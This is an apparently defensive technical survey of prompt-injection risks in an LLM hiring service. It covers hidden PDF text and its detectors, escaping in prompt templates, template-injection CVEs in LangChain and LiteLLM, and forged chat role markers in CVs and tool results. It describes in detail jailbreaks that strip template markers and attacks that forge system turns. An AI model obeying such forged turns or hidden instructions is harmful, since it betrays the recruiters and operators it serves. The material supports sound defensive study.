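The most direct fix is to make $f(x) = m(x)$ by running the filter on the final text, after all extraction and shortening. The developer of the hiring service can do this because the service extracts the text itself. A developer who sends the PDF straight to a model provider usually can't, because the provider converts the file on its own servers and doesn't normally show the result.

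Even a filter that receives exactly what the model receives can't determine from $m(x)$ alone whether text was hidden, because that depends on the difference between $h(x)$ and $m(x)$.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested the effect on 29,322 synthetic PDFs, a third of which contained a hidden instruction. PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for injections and jailbreaks, caught only 25.2% of the injected files in the test set from their extracted text. A detector that combined the text with properties of the file, such as white lettering and coordinates outside the page, caught 971 of 973. The comparison doesn't prove that PromptGuard failed for lack of layout information, since a better-trained classifier might do well on the same text. Detectors that used only the structure of the file also did poorly.

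The combined detector flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. If 100 of 10,000 CVs contained a hidden instruction, a detector with these error rates would catch nearly all 100 but also raise about 400 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be real. The error rates could easily be worse on real CVs, because the test files were one-page documents from the same generator as the training files. The detector also failed on some hiding methods that were not in its training data. With hidden acrostics, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

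Murray's tool directly compares a document's extracted text with what is visible on the page. It first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble common planted instructions. When it finds one, it runs optical character recognition (OCR) on an image of that part of the page and checks whether any extracted words are missing from the image. It detected the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one and raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 conference papers.

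The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the tool would catch instructions worded differently. Murray found most of the documents by searching for typical phrases, some of which are nearly the same as phrases on the tool's own list. A hidden false claim, such as an invented job, would probably not match the list at all.

A service could skip detection and delete all hidden text, but this would break legitimate files. Scanning software often puts an invisible layer of text under the image of a page to make it searchable, so a scanned CV would be left with no text. More selective filters can miss hidden text. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in protection against hidden prompts, removed near-zero-size text and switched-off layers but let white and off-page text through. Kimi K2.6 largely dropped hidden paragraphs, but hidden characters attached to a visible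 code often survived.

### Showing people the same version

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images so that the software never has to shrink them. If the software must transform an image, it should show the user a preview of what the model will receive. The recruiter's text box in the hiring service already provides such a preview for text, so an instruction written in white in the CV would appear there in ordinary type.

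A recruiter with hundreds of applications is unlikely to read every prompt, though, and zero-width characters are as invisible in a text box as on a page. Trail of Bits considers it more important to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action, which helps even if nobody noticed the text.

Another approach is to convert the file once and give the same result to the recruiter, the filter and the model. For text, this means the application handles invisible and look-alike characters before the filter runs, and afterwards changes the content only to add any escaping that the template's slot requires. The developer can't delete every invisible character, because Persian and several Indian languages need some of them for correct spelling.

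For a PDF, the service can render each page as an image and read the text from that, which leaves out anything that isn't visible. Gemini 3's web chat seems to work this way on shorter files. When Liu and Ming gave it one-page documents, it exposed none of the 25 gaps, while Google's API exposed 12. The web chat also exposed none at 40 and 80 pages. When they put the attack at the end of a 120-page file, it exposed 21, apparently because the service had switched to extracting text without telling the user.

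Liu and Ming suspect that processing time is the reason. Rendering pages as images and reading them with OCR took over 20 seconds per document on their machine, while their own scanner, which only checks the file for suspicious structures, took under 0.3 seconds. A service that renders pages and then shrinks the images also becomes vulnerable to the image-scaling attack.

None of these remedies deals with visible instructions. If the applicant asks for a favourable verdict in ordinary black type, $h(x)$, $f(x)$ and $m(x)$ can be identical and the model may still comply. Murray's tool deliberately passes such text because some documents have visible prompts for good reason, such as papers on prompt injection. A recruiter who read the CV would probably notice the request, but employers use screening software so that people don't have to read every CV. If nobody opens the CV, a visible request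 goes unnoticed just as white text would.

Persuasive text doesn't have to look like an instruction. An applicant could repeat the wording of the job description throughout the CV or quote lavish praise from an invented expert. Like a lie about experience, these tactics aren't injections, so a filter for injections wouldn't detect them, and they might fool the recruiter too.

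## Prompt templates in application code

After the hiring service extracts the text of a CV, it inserts the text into its application template. Three problems can arise here. An applicant can put hostile text into a slot of a template that the developer wrote. Someone with more access can change the template, and with it the operations the program performs while filling it. If the template contains a rule, such as an instruction to trust emails that have a certain feature, an attacker can, without changing the template, submit content that satisfies the rule.

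Fixing one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Cleaning up the CV doesn't help if an outsider wrote the template, and a template that nobody can tamper with may still contain a bad rule.

### Filling the hiring template

A template engine is a program that replaces each slot in a template with a run-time value, a step called interpolation. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building LLM applications, supports a widely used engine called Handlebars. Handlebars escapes a value if the slot's name is in double braces and inserts it unchanged if the name is in triple braces. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, with codes that don't.

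Suppose the hiring service uses this template:

```
Compare the candidate with the job. Return JSON with
the fields "verdict", "reasons" and "letter".

Job description: {{job}}

<cv>
{{cv}}
</cv>
```

The two tags are delimiters, which mark where the CV begins and ends. An applicant who guesses the tag can type a closing tag in the middle of the CV, then a sentence in the developer's style, then a new opening tag. If the developer used three braces for the CV, the end of the prompt becomes:

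```
<cv>
Led a team of six at a regional hospital.
</cv>
[sentence imitating the developer]
<cv>
</cv>
```

The applicant's sentence now stands outside the tags, where only the developer's text should be. With two braces, the result is:

```
<cv>
Led a team of six at a regional hospital.
&lt;/cv&gt;
[sentence imitating the developer]
&lt;cv&gt;
</cv>
```

This version is safer because it has only one opening and one closing tag, both written by the developer, and everything from the applicant lies between them. But escaping changed only four characters, the angle brackets, so the model receives the same sentence in both prompts.

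Escaping also has a small drawback. It turns the apostrophe in "O'Brien" and the ampersand in "R&D" into codes, which the model might copy into the letter to the candidate.

### How much escaping helped in the Handlebars study

Some programs write a whole conversation, including role markers, as one string. If an applicant copies those markers into a CV that the program inserts into the string, part of the CV can look like a new system message. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tests whether the choice between two and three braces in a template affects this kind of forgery.

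Rashidi built prompts in seven styles. Six used different role markers, and the seventh used none and gave the attack as a plain instruction. In the first part of the study, which involved no model, Rashidi passed each attack through Handlebars escaping and counted how many kinds of marker came out unchanged. Handlebars escapes angle brackets, ampersands, quotation marks, apostrophes and equals signs, but not square brackets, colons or the hashes that begin a heading in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Markers made of angle brackets therefore never survived, while "Human:" and Markdown headings always did. Meta's Llama 2 format uses both sorts of marker, and a third of its markers survived.

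The second part used 16 scenarios, two from each of eight kinds of application, such as customer support and translation. Each prompt contained a secret for the model to protect, a legitimate task, and one slot controlled by the attacker. The hijacking attack told the model to abandon the task and print an unusual code word, and the other attack told it to reveal the secret. A program then searched the answer for the exact code word or secret. Rashidi ran every combination three times on four models, for a total of 5,760 trials. The 384 trials without an attack produced no false matches.

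GPT-4o mini gives the clearest results because its success rates were not all close to 0% or 100%:

| Markers in the prompt | Share surviving escaping | Hijacked, three braces | Hijacked, two braces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain instruction) | n/a | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 1.00 | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 format | 0.33 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | 0.00 | 15% | 10% |
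| Llama 3 format | 0.00 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0.00 | 94% | 75% |

Escaping lowered the success rate only where it had altered the markers, as the first part of the study predicted, and sometimes not by much. The XML attack still worked 75% of the time after escaping had destroyed every forged tag, and the plain instruction, which had no forged tags, worked about 90% of the time. Escaping can remove only the share of an attack's success that depends on the markers.

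The choice of model mattered far more than escaping. Across all seven styles, escaping reduced hijacking from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini, though the second difference could easily be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 0% with or without escaping. Models revealed the secret at most 35% of the time, less often than they printed the code word, and escaping made no statistically significant difference to how often they revealed it on any model.

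The survival figures show that escaping leaves two of the seven styles, "Human:" and Markdown, fully exposed and Llama 2 partly protected, although Rashidi concludes that three are fully exposed. The broader conclusion still holds. HTML escaping protects some prompt formats because they happen to use the same characters as HTML, and the engine doesn't warn developers whose formats use different ones.

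The success rates deserve caution. The study is a preprint by one author, and three of its four models were already old when it appeared in June 2026. Each percentage in the table comes from 16 scenarios, so the fall from 56% to 12% is roughly a fall from nine scenarios to two. Rashidi ran the scenarios at the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, so the two extra runs added little information.

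Rashidi also placed the developer's instructions in the same user message as the attack. Sending them in a separate system message gives the model more help telling the two apart, so an application that does this might resist attacks better than these figures suggest. Forged markers could be more dangerous in software that converts them into reserved tokens, which didn't happen in these tests. Rashidi tried each attack only in a prompt with matching markers. A real attacker facing a Llama 3 prompt could try a plain instruction without markers, and Rashidi didn't measure how often that would work.

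### Why escaped text is not inert

Escaping works best when ordinary software, rather than a model, interprets the delimiters. In Semantic Kernel, for example, developers can write a prompt with message tags, and an XML parser converts each tagged passage into a real message with a role, as Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) explains. At the time, a slot's value could itself contain message tags. If the hiring service had worked this way, an applicant's forged tag would have created a real system message, regardless of the model.

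Semantic Kernel now escapes inserted values unless the developer turns this off. In an example from its documentation, Microsoft fills a slot with a closing tag followed by a forged system message. Because the value is escaped, the parser doesn't read the tags in it as markup, and it creates one user message and no system message. Semantic Kernel then decodes the value before sending it, so the model receives the forged tags exactly as the attacker typed them, but inside that user message.

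Escaping fully protects the parser, which responds only to particular characters that the attacker can no longer supply. But a language model also responds to style, as Ye and colleagues found with role labels, so text that sounds like the developer can still mislead the model even when it is inside the correct tags.

Escaping has to match the format the software uses. Semantic Kernel also supports Liquid templates, in which a word such as "system" followed by a colon starts a message. HTML escaping would leave that colon unchanged. According to a change description reproduced by Dependabot, a service that updates software libraries, Semantic Kernel replaces every colon in an inserted value with a code before filling the template, then restores the colons afterwards. Rashidi likewise recommends neutralising whichever role markers the application uses.

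Values with several parts, such as a candidate record with separate fields for the name, CV and cover letter, are harder to escape automatically. Since August 2025, Semantic Kernel has raised an error when a Handlebars or Liquid template receives such an object without explicit configuration (Microsoft, 2025). The developer must encode the fields by hand and then set an option that marks the value as safe to insert. Raising an error is better than silently leaving a field unprotected, but a developer in a hurry could set the option to get rid of the error and forget to encode the fields.

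A developer can also make delimiters harder to forge by generating a random one for every request, since an applicant can't close a tag without guessing its name. This works for prompts in any format and doesn't alter apostrophes in the CV. Like escaping, it accurately shows the model which text came from the CV. Whether the model then follows instructions in that text depends on its training.

### When an outsider can write the template

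So far, the developer has written the template. If the hiring service instead lets each employer write its own, an employer could give the model bad instructions, but the more serious danger is to the server, because a template engine may do much more than insert text.

In many engines a slot can hold an expression as well as a name. For example, the slot "candidate.name" makes the engine read the name field of a candidate record that the program passes in. This is useful for templates with many fields. But in Python, the language of much LLM software, objects also have internal attributes that no template author should need. A chain of these can lead from an object to one of its functions, then to the global variables of the file that defines the function, and then to the environment variables, where services often keep passwords and access keys. If a template contains such a chain, the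 engine follows it and puts whatever it finds into the prompt.

The secret leaks before the application queries the model, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. They can look for the secret in a preview of the prompt or ask the model to repeat it. This is template injection, which MITRE's catalogue lists as CWE-1336, separately from prompt injection. The *CWE-1336* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, defines the weakness as a failure to neutralise input that a template engine can interpret as expressions or other code.

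LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications, had a flaw of this kind. MITRE's official record, *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-65106, published on 21 November 2025. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, includes the maintainers' explanation. LangChain accepts three template formats. In the simplest, which follows Python's string formatting, LangChain extracted the names of the slots without checking that they were plain names, so it accepted attribute chains and evaluated them.

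Two things limited the damage. LangChain's templates could read attributes but not call functions, so the flaw could leak data but didn't directly let an attacker run code. An attacker could also reach little if the application passed in only simple strings, whereas a chat message object offered a path to environment variables. OSV rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* rates it "Important" rather than "Moderate". Both ratings apply to applications that accept templates from outsiders. OSV adds that most applications aren't vulnerable because they either use no templates or have them fixed in their code.

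LangChain's first fix, which restricted slots in the simple format to plain names, was incomplete. In April 2026, OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) recorded a second flaw, CVE-2026-40087. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2563* (2026), two kinds of template, one of them for images, had never received the new check. The check also missed expressions nested inside formatting instructions, such as the part of a slot that sets the number of decimal places, though these usually caused an error rather than a leak. OSV rates the second flaw 5.3. It notes that applications whose users write templates often pass in only simple values, while those that pass in rich objects tend to keep the templates under the developer's control, so the worst case requires an unusual combination of user-written templates and rich objects.

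The maintainers also restricted Jinja2, the most powerful of the three formats, by blocking all access to attributes. This broke legitimate templates, so they removed the restriction in version 1.1.3. They advise using Jinja2 only for templates from trusted sources. The decision is reasonable, but an application that accepts Jinja2 templates from its users can't rely on LangChain's fix.

Without a sandbox, a restricted mode that blocks risky operations, Jinja2 may let a template's author run any code on the server. LiteLLM, a proxy through which a company's programs can reach many models, had this flaw. According to *CVE-2026-42203* in the US National Vulnerability Database, its function for testing prompts accepted templates from users and filled them without a sandbox. Anyone with a valid key for the proxy could use the function to run code inside the proxy process. That process may hold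 the company's database passwords and the keys for its model providers, so an employee with permission to send prompts could have obtained those credentials. The maintainers' advisory, as reproduced in Docker's *GHSA-xqmj-j6mv-4862*, reports that version 1.83.7 switched to a sandboxed renderer.

Other projects made the same mistake. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44209* describes it in Banks, a library for writing prompts, where users could run code if an application used their text as the template. CIRCL also lists an April 2026 record for unsandboxed Jinja2 in Giskard. None of these records shows that anyone exploited the flaws, but they do show developers treating a prompt template as harmless text even though the engine runs it as a program.

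Unlike prompt injection, template injection has a complete solution, similar to the parameterised query. The developer keeps the template in the application's code and lets outsiders supply only values. The engine parses the template before inserting the values, so it treats any braces or expressions in a CV as plain text. OSV gives a safe example in which the template has one slot for a question and the user's input only fills that slot.

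A developer can lose this protection by accident. If the program pastes the CV into a string and then gives the whole string to the engine as a template, the engine will evaluate any expressions in the CV. The same thing happens if the program runs a filled template through the engine again. The hiring service would make this mistake if it ran the recruiter's edited prompt, which already contains the applicant's CV, back through the engine, perhaps to fill in a date that the recruiter had added. The service should insert the date some other way.

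The LangChain maintainers suggest building an ordinary chatbot's messages directly in code, without templates. This removes the template engine and its flaws, but the user's text still reaches the model.

### Rules that an attacker can satisfy

What a developer writes in a template can help an attacker even if the template is fixed in the code and every slot is properly escaped. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) studied this in email assistants that decide whether to open or block a link.

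Litvak assembled 2,000 emails, half of them phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into visiting a malicious page. A language model wrote the text of the emails, and the phishing half contained real malicious links. Eleven models judged every email under ten different sets of instructions, which gave 220,000 decisions. Changing only the wording of the instructions had a large effect. GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told that its boss was busy and valued efficiency.

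Averaged over all the models, the general security-first instructions caught 93% of phishing but also blocked 57% of legitimate emails. Litvak therefore wrote a more specific rule, which told the model to compare the domain of the sender's address with the domain of the link and to base its decision primarily on whether they matched. With this rule, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate emails.

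An attacker can satisfy the rule by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. The domains matched in 73 of the phishing emails. The table compares how often the eleven models, on average, blocked these emails and the other phishing emails.

| Instruction to the model | Other phishing blocked | Matching-domain phishing blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task only | 54.9% | 81.2% |
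| Put security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Check that the domains match | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Check the domains and distrust the content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Block if there is any doubt | 98.6% | 87.9% |

The drop from 84.6% to 43.1% that Litvak emphasises compares two different groups of emails. Reading down the last column gives a cleaner comparison because the emails are the same. Models given only the basic task blocked 81.2% of the matching-domain emails, and the specific rule cut that almost in half. The basic instructions weren't a better filter overall, since they also blocked 23% of legitimate emails on average, but they didn't tell the model to trust something the attacker controlled.

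The emails in this experiment didn't need to contain instructions to the model. By Liu, Jia and colleagues' definition, this isn't prompt injection, because there is no injected task. The models did the developer's task as the developer had asked. One model noticed a suspicious link path containing a bank's name and replied that this "does not override domain consistency". Litvak reports that 98% of the longer answers that let an email through reasoned along these lines. That figure comes from a keyword search with terms as broad as "domain" and "no red flags", and the most common single pattern appears in 65% of the answers. The matching domains clearly influenced many decisions, but the 98% is probably too high.

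Some models resisted, including Qwen 3, which blocked 94.5% of the matching-domain emails under the domain rule. Litvak attributes this to Qwen's use of several signals at once. A simpler explanation is that Qwen blocks a lot of email. Even with the specialised instructions that suited it best, it blocked 43.3% of the legitimate messages. Litvak also argues that narrow rules can make good detectors worse, citing Claude Haiku 4.5, whose detection rate fell from 94.6% to 75.4%. But under the general instructions Haiku had also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails, so its high starting rate is little evidence of skill at detection.

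Litvak then tried to fix the rule by warning the model that attackers can register matching domains and allowing it to block emails that looked suspicious even when the domains matched. This worked fairly well on GPT-4o mini, raising detection of the matching-domain emails from 30.1% to 76.7% while blocking 8.2% of legitimate messages. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same wording raised detection to 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate email. A developer who changes models therefore has to retest even an unchanged template.

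Litvak also took ten emails that had got past the repaired instructions on three models and reran them on the same models, which let through between seven and nine of the ten. This doesn't show how often the repair fails in general, because Litvak chose emails that had already got past it. The models' answers are more informative than the count. GPT-4o mini described a domain that Litvak identifies as the attacker's as "established", though it could not check from the email alone when the domain was registered. Litvak suggests giving the model access to domain registration records, but did not test this.

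The rule's low rate of false alarms also depended on the test set, where 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. Real senders often link to other sites, for example to share a document or a video call. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails of this kind, GPT-4o mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. The study is also limited by having a single independent researcher, only 73 emails in the crucial group, and none of the slower, more capable models. It didn't test whether attackers who can't see the instructions would work out the rule, but they wouldn't have to, since anyone who registers a matching domain to look respectable would pass the check without knowing about it.

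The hiring template could easily contain a similar rule. Suppose the developer wants consistent verdicts and adds an instruction to favour candidates whose CVs mention every skill in the job description. An applicant could satisfy the rule by repeating the wording of the job description, without seeing the template, so keeping the template secret would hardly help. A better basis for the verdict would be something the applicant doesn't write, such as a check with the body that issues nursing licences.

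## Chat templates and forged role markers

Before the hiring service queries its model, the chat template joins the developer's system message and the user message containing the CV into one string, with markers around each. If a CV contains the same characters as those markers, the model may treat part of the CV as a message from someone else.

### From a list of messages to one sequence

*TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides a chat template into five elements: the system message, the user and assistant messages, role markers that name each speaker, delimiters that separate the turns, and a generation hint. The hint opens the assistant's turn so the model continues with an answer.

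For a single user message $m$, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write the model's input as

$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus m \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2,$$

where $b$ marks the start of a turn, $e$ marks its end, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the roles "user" and "assistant", and $\oplus$ joins sequences. The final $b \oplus r_2$ is the generation hint.

Suppose the message is a CV with ordinary text $c$, followed by the characters of an end marker, a start marker, the role "system" (written $r_s$) and a sentence $a$ from the applicant. The input becomes

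$$x = b \oplus r_1 \oplus c \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_s \oplus a \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2.$$

If the tokenizer converts the forged markers the same way as real ones, the model receives the same sequence as if the developer had sent $a$ as a system message. HTML escaping breaks only some kinds of marker.

A tokenizer can encode the twelve-character start-of-turn marker in the Qwen3 models as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so a reader can't tell from a text log which one the model received. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) checked six markers in vLLM, a common program for running models on a server, and found that vLLM produced the reserved token even when the characters came from a user message or a tool result. Hosted services can instead reject text that contains such markers.

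### Breaking the format to get past safety training

Jiang and colleagues noticed that a chat template sets a rigid format for the model, but a malicious user can break it. They studied two such attacks. In a format mismatch attack, the user removes or changes the markers. In a message overflow attack, the user's text continues past the generation hint and supplies the first words of the assistant's answer.

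Researchers sent 520 harmful requests to eight models and used a classifier to judge the answers. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers when asked directly. The rate rose to 50.0% when all the role markers were removed, and to 84.2% when the assistant's turn already contained a short, agreeable opening. Removing the markers raised the rate on GPT-3.5 from 6.3% to 76.9%. This is probably because the models had learned to refuse in conversations with the usual markers, and that behavior only partly carried over to text without them.

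Jiang and colleagues also measured success by counting every answer without a refusal as harmful, which gives much higher rates. On Vicuna, an early open-weight model, removing the markers succeeded 90.6% of the time by this measure but 40.4% according to the classifier. An answer without a refusal can still be useless. For example, Llama 3 8B produced meaningless repetitions when Shen and colleagues removed its template.

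These models date from 2023 and 2024. Users could not remove the markers through the Gemini and Claude interfaces. Jiang and colleagues greatly reduced the vulnerability by training a model on the attacks, but the model's general performance fell significantly.

Shen and colleagues later automated the search for harmful formats with fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs. Their program changes one element of the template at a time, keeps the versions that produce more harmful answers, and tries to preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. On twelve open-weight models, it reached an average success rate of 98.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.1%.

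Anyone who can replace the template of an open-weight model usually runs that model and could weaken its safety training in other ways, so the 98.2% matters less to a service that controls its own template. Shen and colleagues couldn't change the templates of five commercial models, so they put the altered format inside the prompt instead and report success rates of 80% to 100%. All these attacks are jailbreaks by the person using the model, whereas the job applicant is an outsider who controls one document.

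### Forging a turn in a tool result

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) let the attacker control only the text that a tool returns to an agent. They compared an ordinary injection, which puts an attention-grabbing sentence before the attacker's instruction, with a version that uses the target model's own format to wrap that sentence in forged system markers and the instruction in forged user markers.

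They used two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the agent one poisoned tool response and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo has the agent carry out whole tasks, such as making a bank payment, and checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. Across six open-weight models, the forged format raised average success from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The gain on AgentDojo varied widely:

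| Model | Plain injection | Injection in the model's own format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

Forged role markers also let an attacker fake a conversation. Chang and colleagues wrote seven-turn exchanges in which a fake user gradually leads a fake assistant to accept the attacker's request. When these exchanges used the model's own format, they succeeded more often than the single forged instruction on four of the six models tested on AgentDojo, reaching 80.5% on Qwen3. They succeeded less often on Llama 4 and Kimi-K2.

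The forged chat format usually had to match the target model's own. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of injections in its own format and at most 0.3% of those in any of six other formats, which suggests that it doesn't treat all text that looks like a chat transcript as authoritative. Still, some formats worked across related models. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss format raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, although OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's template. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same format did worse than a plain injection. An attacker who doesn't know which model an application uses can combine several formats, which beat the plain attack on all three models that Chang and colleagues tested.

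A developer might try to delete markers from tool results before the model receives them. Chang and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the characters in their forged templates, enough to get past a filter that searches for exact strings, and the attacks still succeeded more often than the plain injection. In another of their tests, which Zhan and colleagues cite, replacing letters in the markers with look-alikes cut the success rate on Qwen3 from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain injection. Both changes alter the visible text and the tokens, so neither test shows which one made the forged markers effective.

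### Keeping the text the same and changing the tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving models the same characters in different tokens. Their attacker controls one tool result, which contains an end to the tool's turn, a forged system turn with the attacker's instruction, and the start of a new user turn. They ran the attack in four conditions:

- **Reserved:** each forged marker reaches the model as its reserved token.
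- **Split:** each forged marker reaches the model as several ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers keep their reserved tokens, but the researchers break up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt has as many tokens as in the split condition.
- **Plaintext:** plain role labels replace the markers.

The first three conditions have identical text. The matched condition is needed because splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by 31 to 33 tokens on Llama 3.1, and the extra tokens might affect the model by themselves. The researchers define the *identity gap* as

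$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. This is how much the attacker gains from the reserved tokens when the text and the token count stay the same.

These are the results for 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool:

| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
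| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

On Llama, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of the 400 cases with reserved tokens (about 393). Breaking up ordinary words lowered the success rate only to 97.8%, so the extra tokens alone had little effect. Splitting the markers lowered it to 39.7%, which is 58.1 points below the rate with ordinary words broken up (Zhan and colleagues give 58.2; the rates here are rounded). The split attack was also 11.9 points less successful than the plaintext one, so without reserved tokens, the attacker would have done better not to forge markers.

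The gap was similar when the researchers drew different cases, ran the model in different software or forged the turns in a different order. Breaking up the words right next to the markers reduced the gap on Llama, but it stayed above 40 points. In a second set of cases, where the attacker wanted to steal data, the gap was 39 to 66 points on the same three models and close to zero on Qwen3-8B.

The effect was smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks. On the banking tasks, attacks against Llama succeeded 19.1% of the time in the matched condition and 6.7% in the split condition. The gap could not be near 58 points because even the attack with reserved tokens succeeded only 22.5% of the time. Splitting the markers still cut the success rate by about two thirds.

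### Why Qwen3-8B followed the text

On Qwen3-8B, the split attack's success rate was 55 points higher than the plaintext attack's, so the markers' text had a large effect even without their reserved tokens. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points. On Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, the same change altered it by less than 5 points.

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the split attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while attacks with reserved tokens became slightly more successful. The gap between the two attacks grew from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points. The model seems to have used its reasoning to infer from the text that a new turn had begun, which it didn't need to do when it received the reserved token.

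This family also produced an apparently contrary result. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for effective forged templates without access to a model's internals. The program instructs a model to number its replies, then inserts a fake exchange that contains a second reply. If the model numbers its next reply three, it has treated the fake exchange as real, and the program keeps looking for similar templates.

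The best templates averaged a 79.76% success rate on AgentDojo, mostly against closed commercial models. Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents at a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities. In one case, text in a web page's comments gave them control of an agent's cloud desktop.

To find out why forged chat templates worked, researchers took attacks that succeeded on Qwen3-8B with the template but failed as plain text, and split the template's markers into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. It fell to 46.29% when they replaced the markers' angle brackets with HTML codes, and to 0.05% when they removed the brackets. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like text, not special tokens.

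Zhan and colleagues ran the same character-by-character split on Qwen3-8B and counted completed attacks. The success rate was 54 points lower than with a control of the same length. They then tried to reproduce Deng and colleagues' measure by supplying the start of a tool call and calculating the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, that probability started above 99% in every selected case and barely changed. On Llama, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

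The measure could not show an effect on Qwen3-8B because the probability stayed close to 100%. Supplying the start of the call also hides cases where the model would not have called a tool. This convincingly explains the null result if the reconstruction is accurate, but Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of generating the target tool-call token, which could mean something slightly different.

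The two studies agree that the text of the markers matters on Qwen3-8B. Deng and colleagues were wrong to draw a general conclusion about special tokens from a single model and a measure that was already at its maximum.

### Replacing the vector behind a marker

Before its first layer, a language model uses a lookup table to replace each token with a learned list of numbers, its input vector. Zhan and colleagues kept the prompt's tokens the same and changed only the vectors at the forged markers. They ran 510 cases on two models.

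| Vector at the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's vector | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's vector | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| *Markers split into ordinary tokens, for comparison* | *39.8%* | *78.2%* |

On Llama, an ordinary token's vector worked as well as the marker's own if the two were similar enough. The authority therefore comes from the vector, and other tokens with similar vectors can have it. Averaging the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker recovered only part of the effect.

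The result for Qwen3-8B is less informative because splitting the markers had reduced the attack's success by only about 6 points in this experiment, so a replacement vector had little to restore. The other reserved tokens that supplied vectors were an end-of-text token on Qwen and a tool-call token on Llama. Both mark structure, so the models may be responding to a general sign of structure rather than a precise signal that a new turn has begun.

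Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn this response during the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, where reserved markers appear only at real boundaries between turns. They compared three chat models with their versions from before that training. When the markers were reserved tokens, each chat model favoured the attacker's tool more strongly than its earlier version did, and none of the earlier versions showed a clear preference for reserved markers. The change ranged from 1.1 to 7.7 on the scale of the models' raw scores.

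### Encoding forged markers as ordinary text

The company that runs the model also runs the tokenizer, so it can choose how to encode an attacker's markers. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, provides a tokenizer option that encodes special tokens as ordinary text. Turning it on puts the attacker in the split condition. The option works only on tokens that the model's configuration declares as special, and many configurations leave out the markers around tool calls and tool results.

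Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 of the models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker as a single token that an attacker could insert. An agent receives most of its untrusted text through tool results. On the four models where they tested forged tool markers, the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points. Forged tool turns had a success rate 18 to 51 points lower than forged system turns, so the option still blocks the more dangerous forgery.

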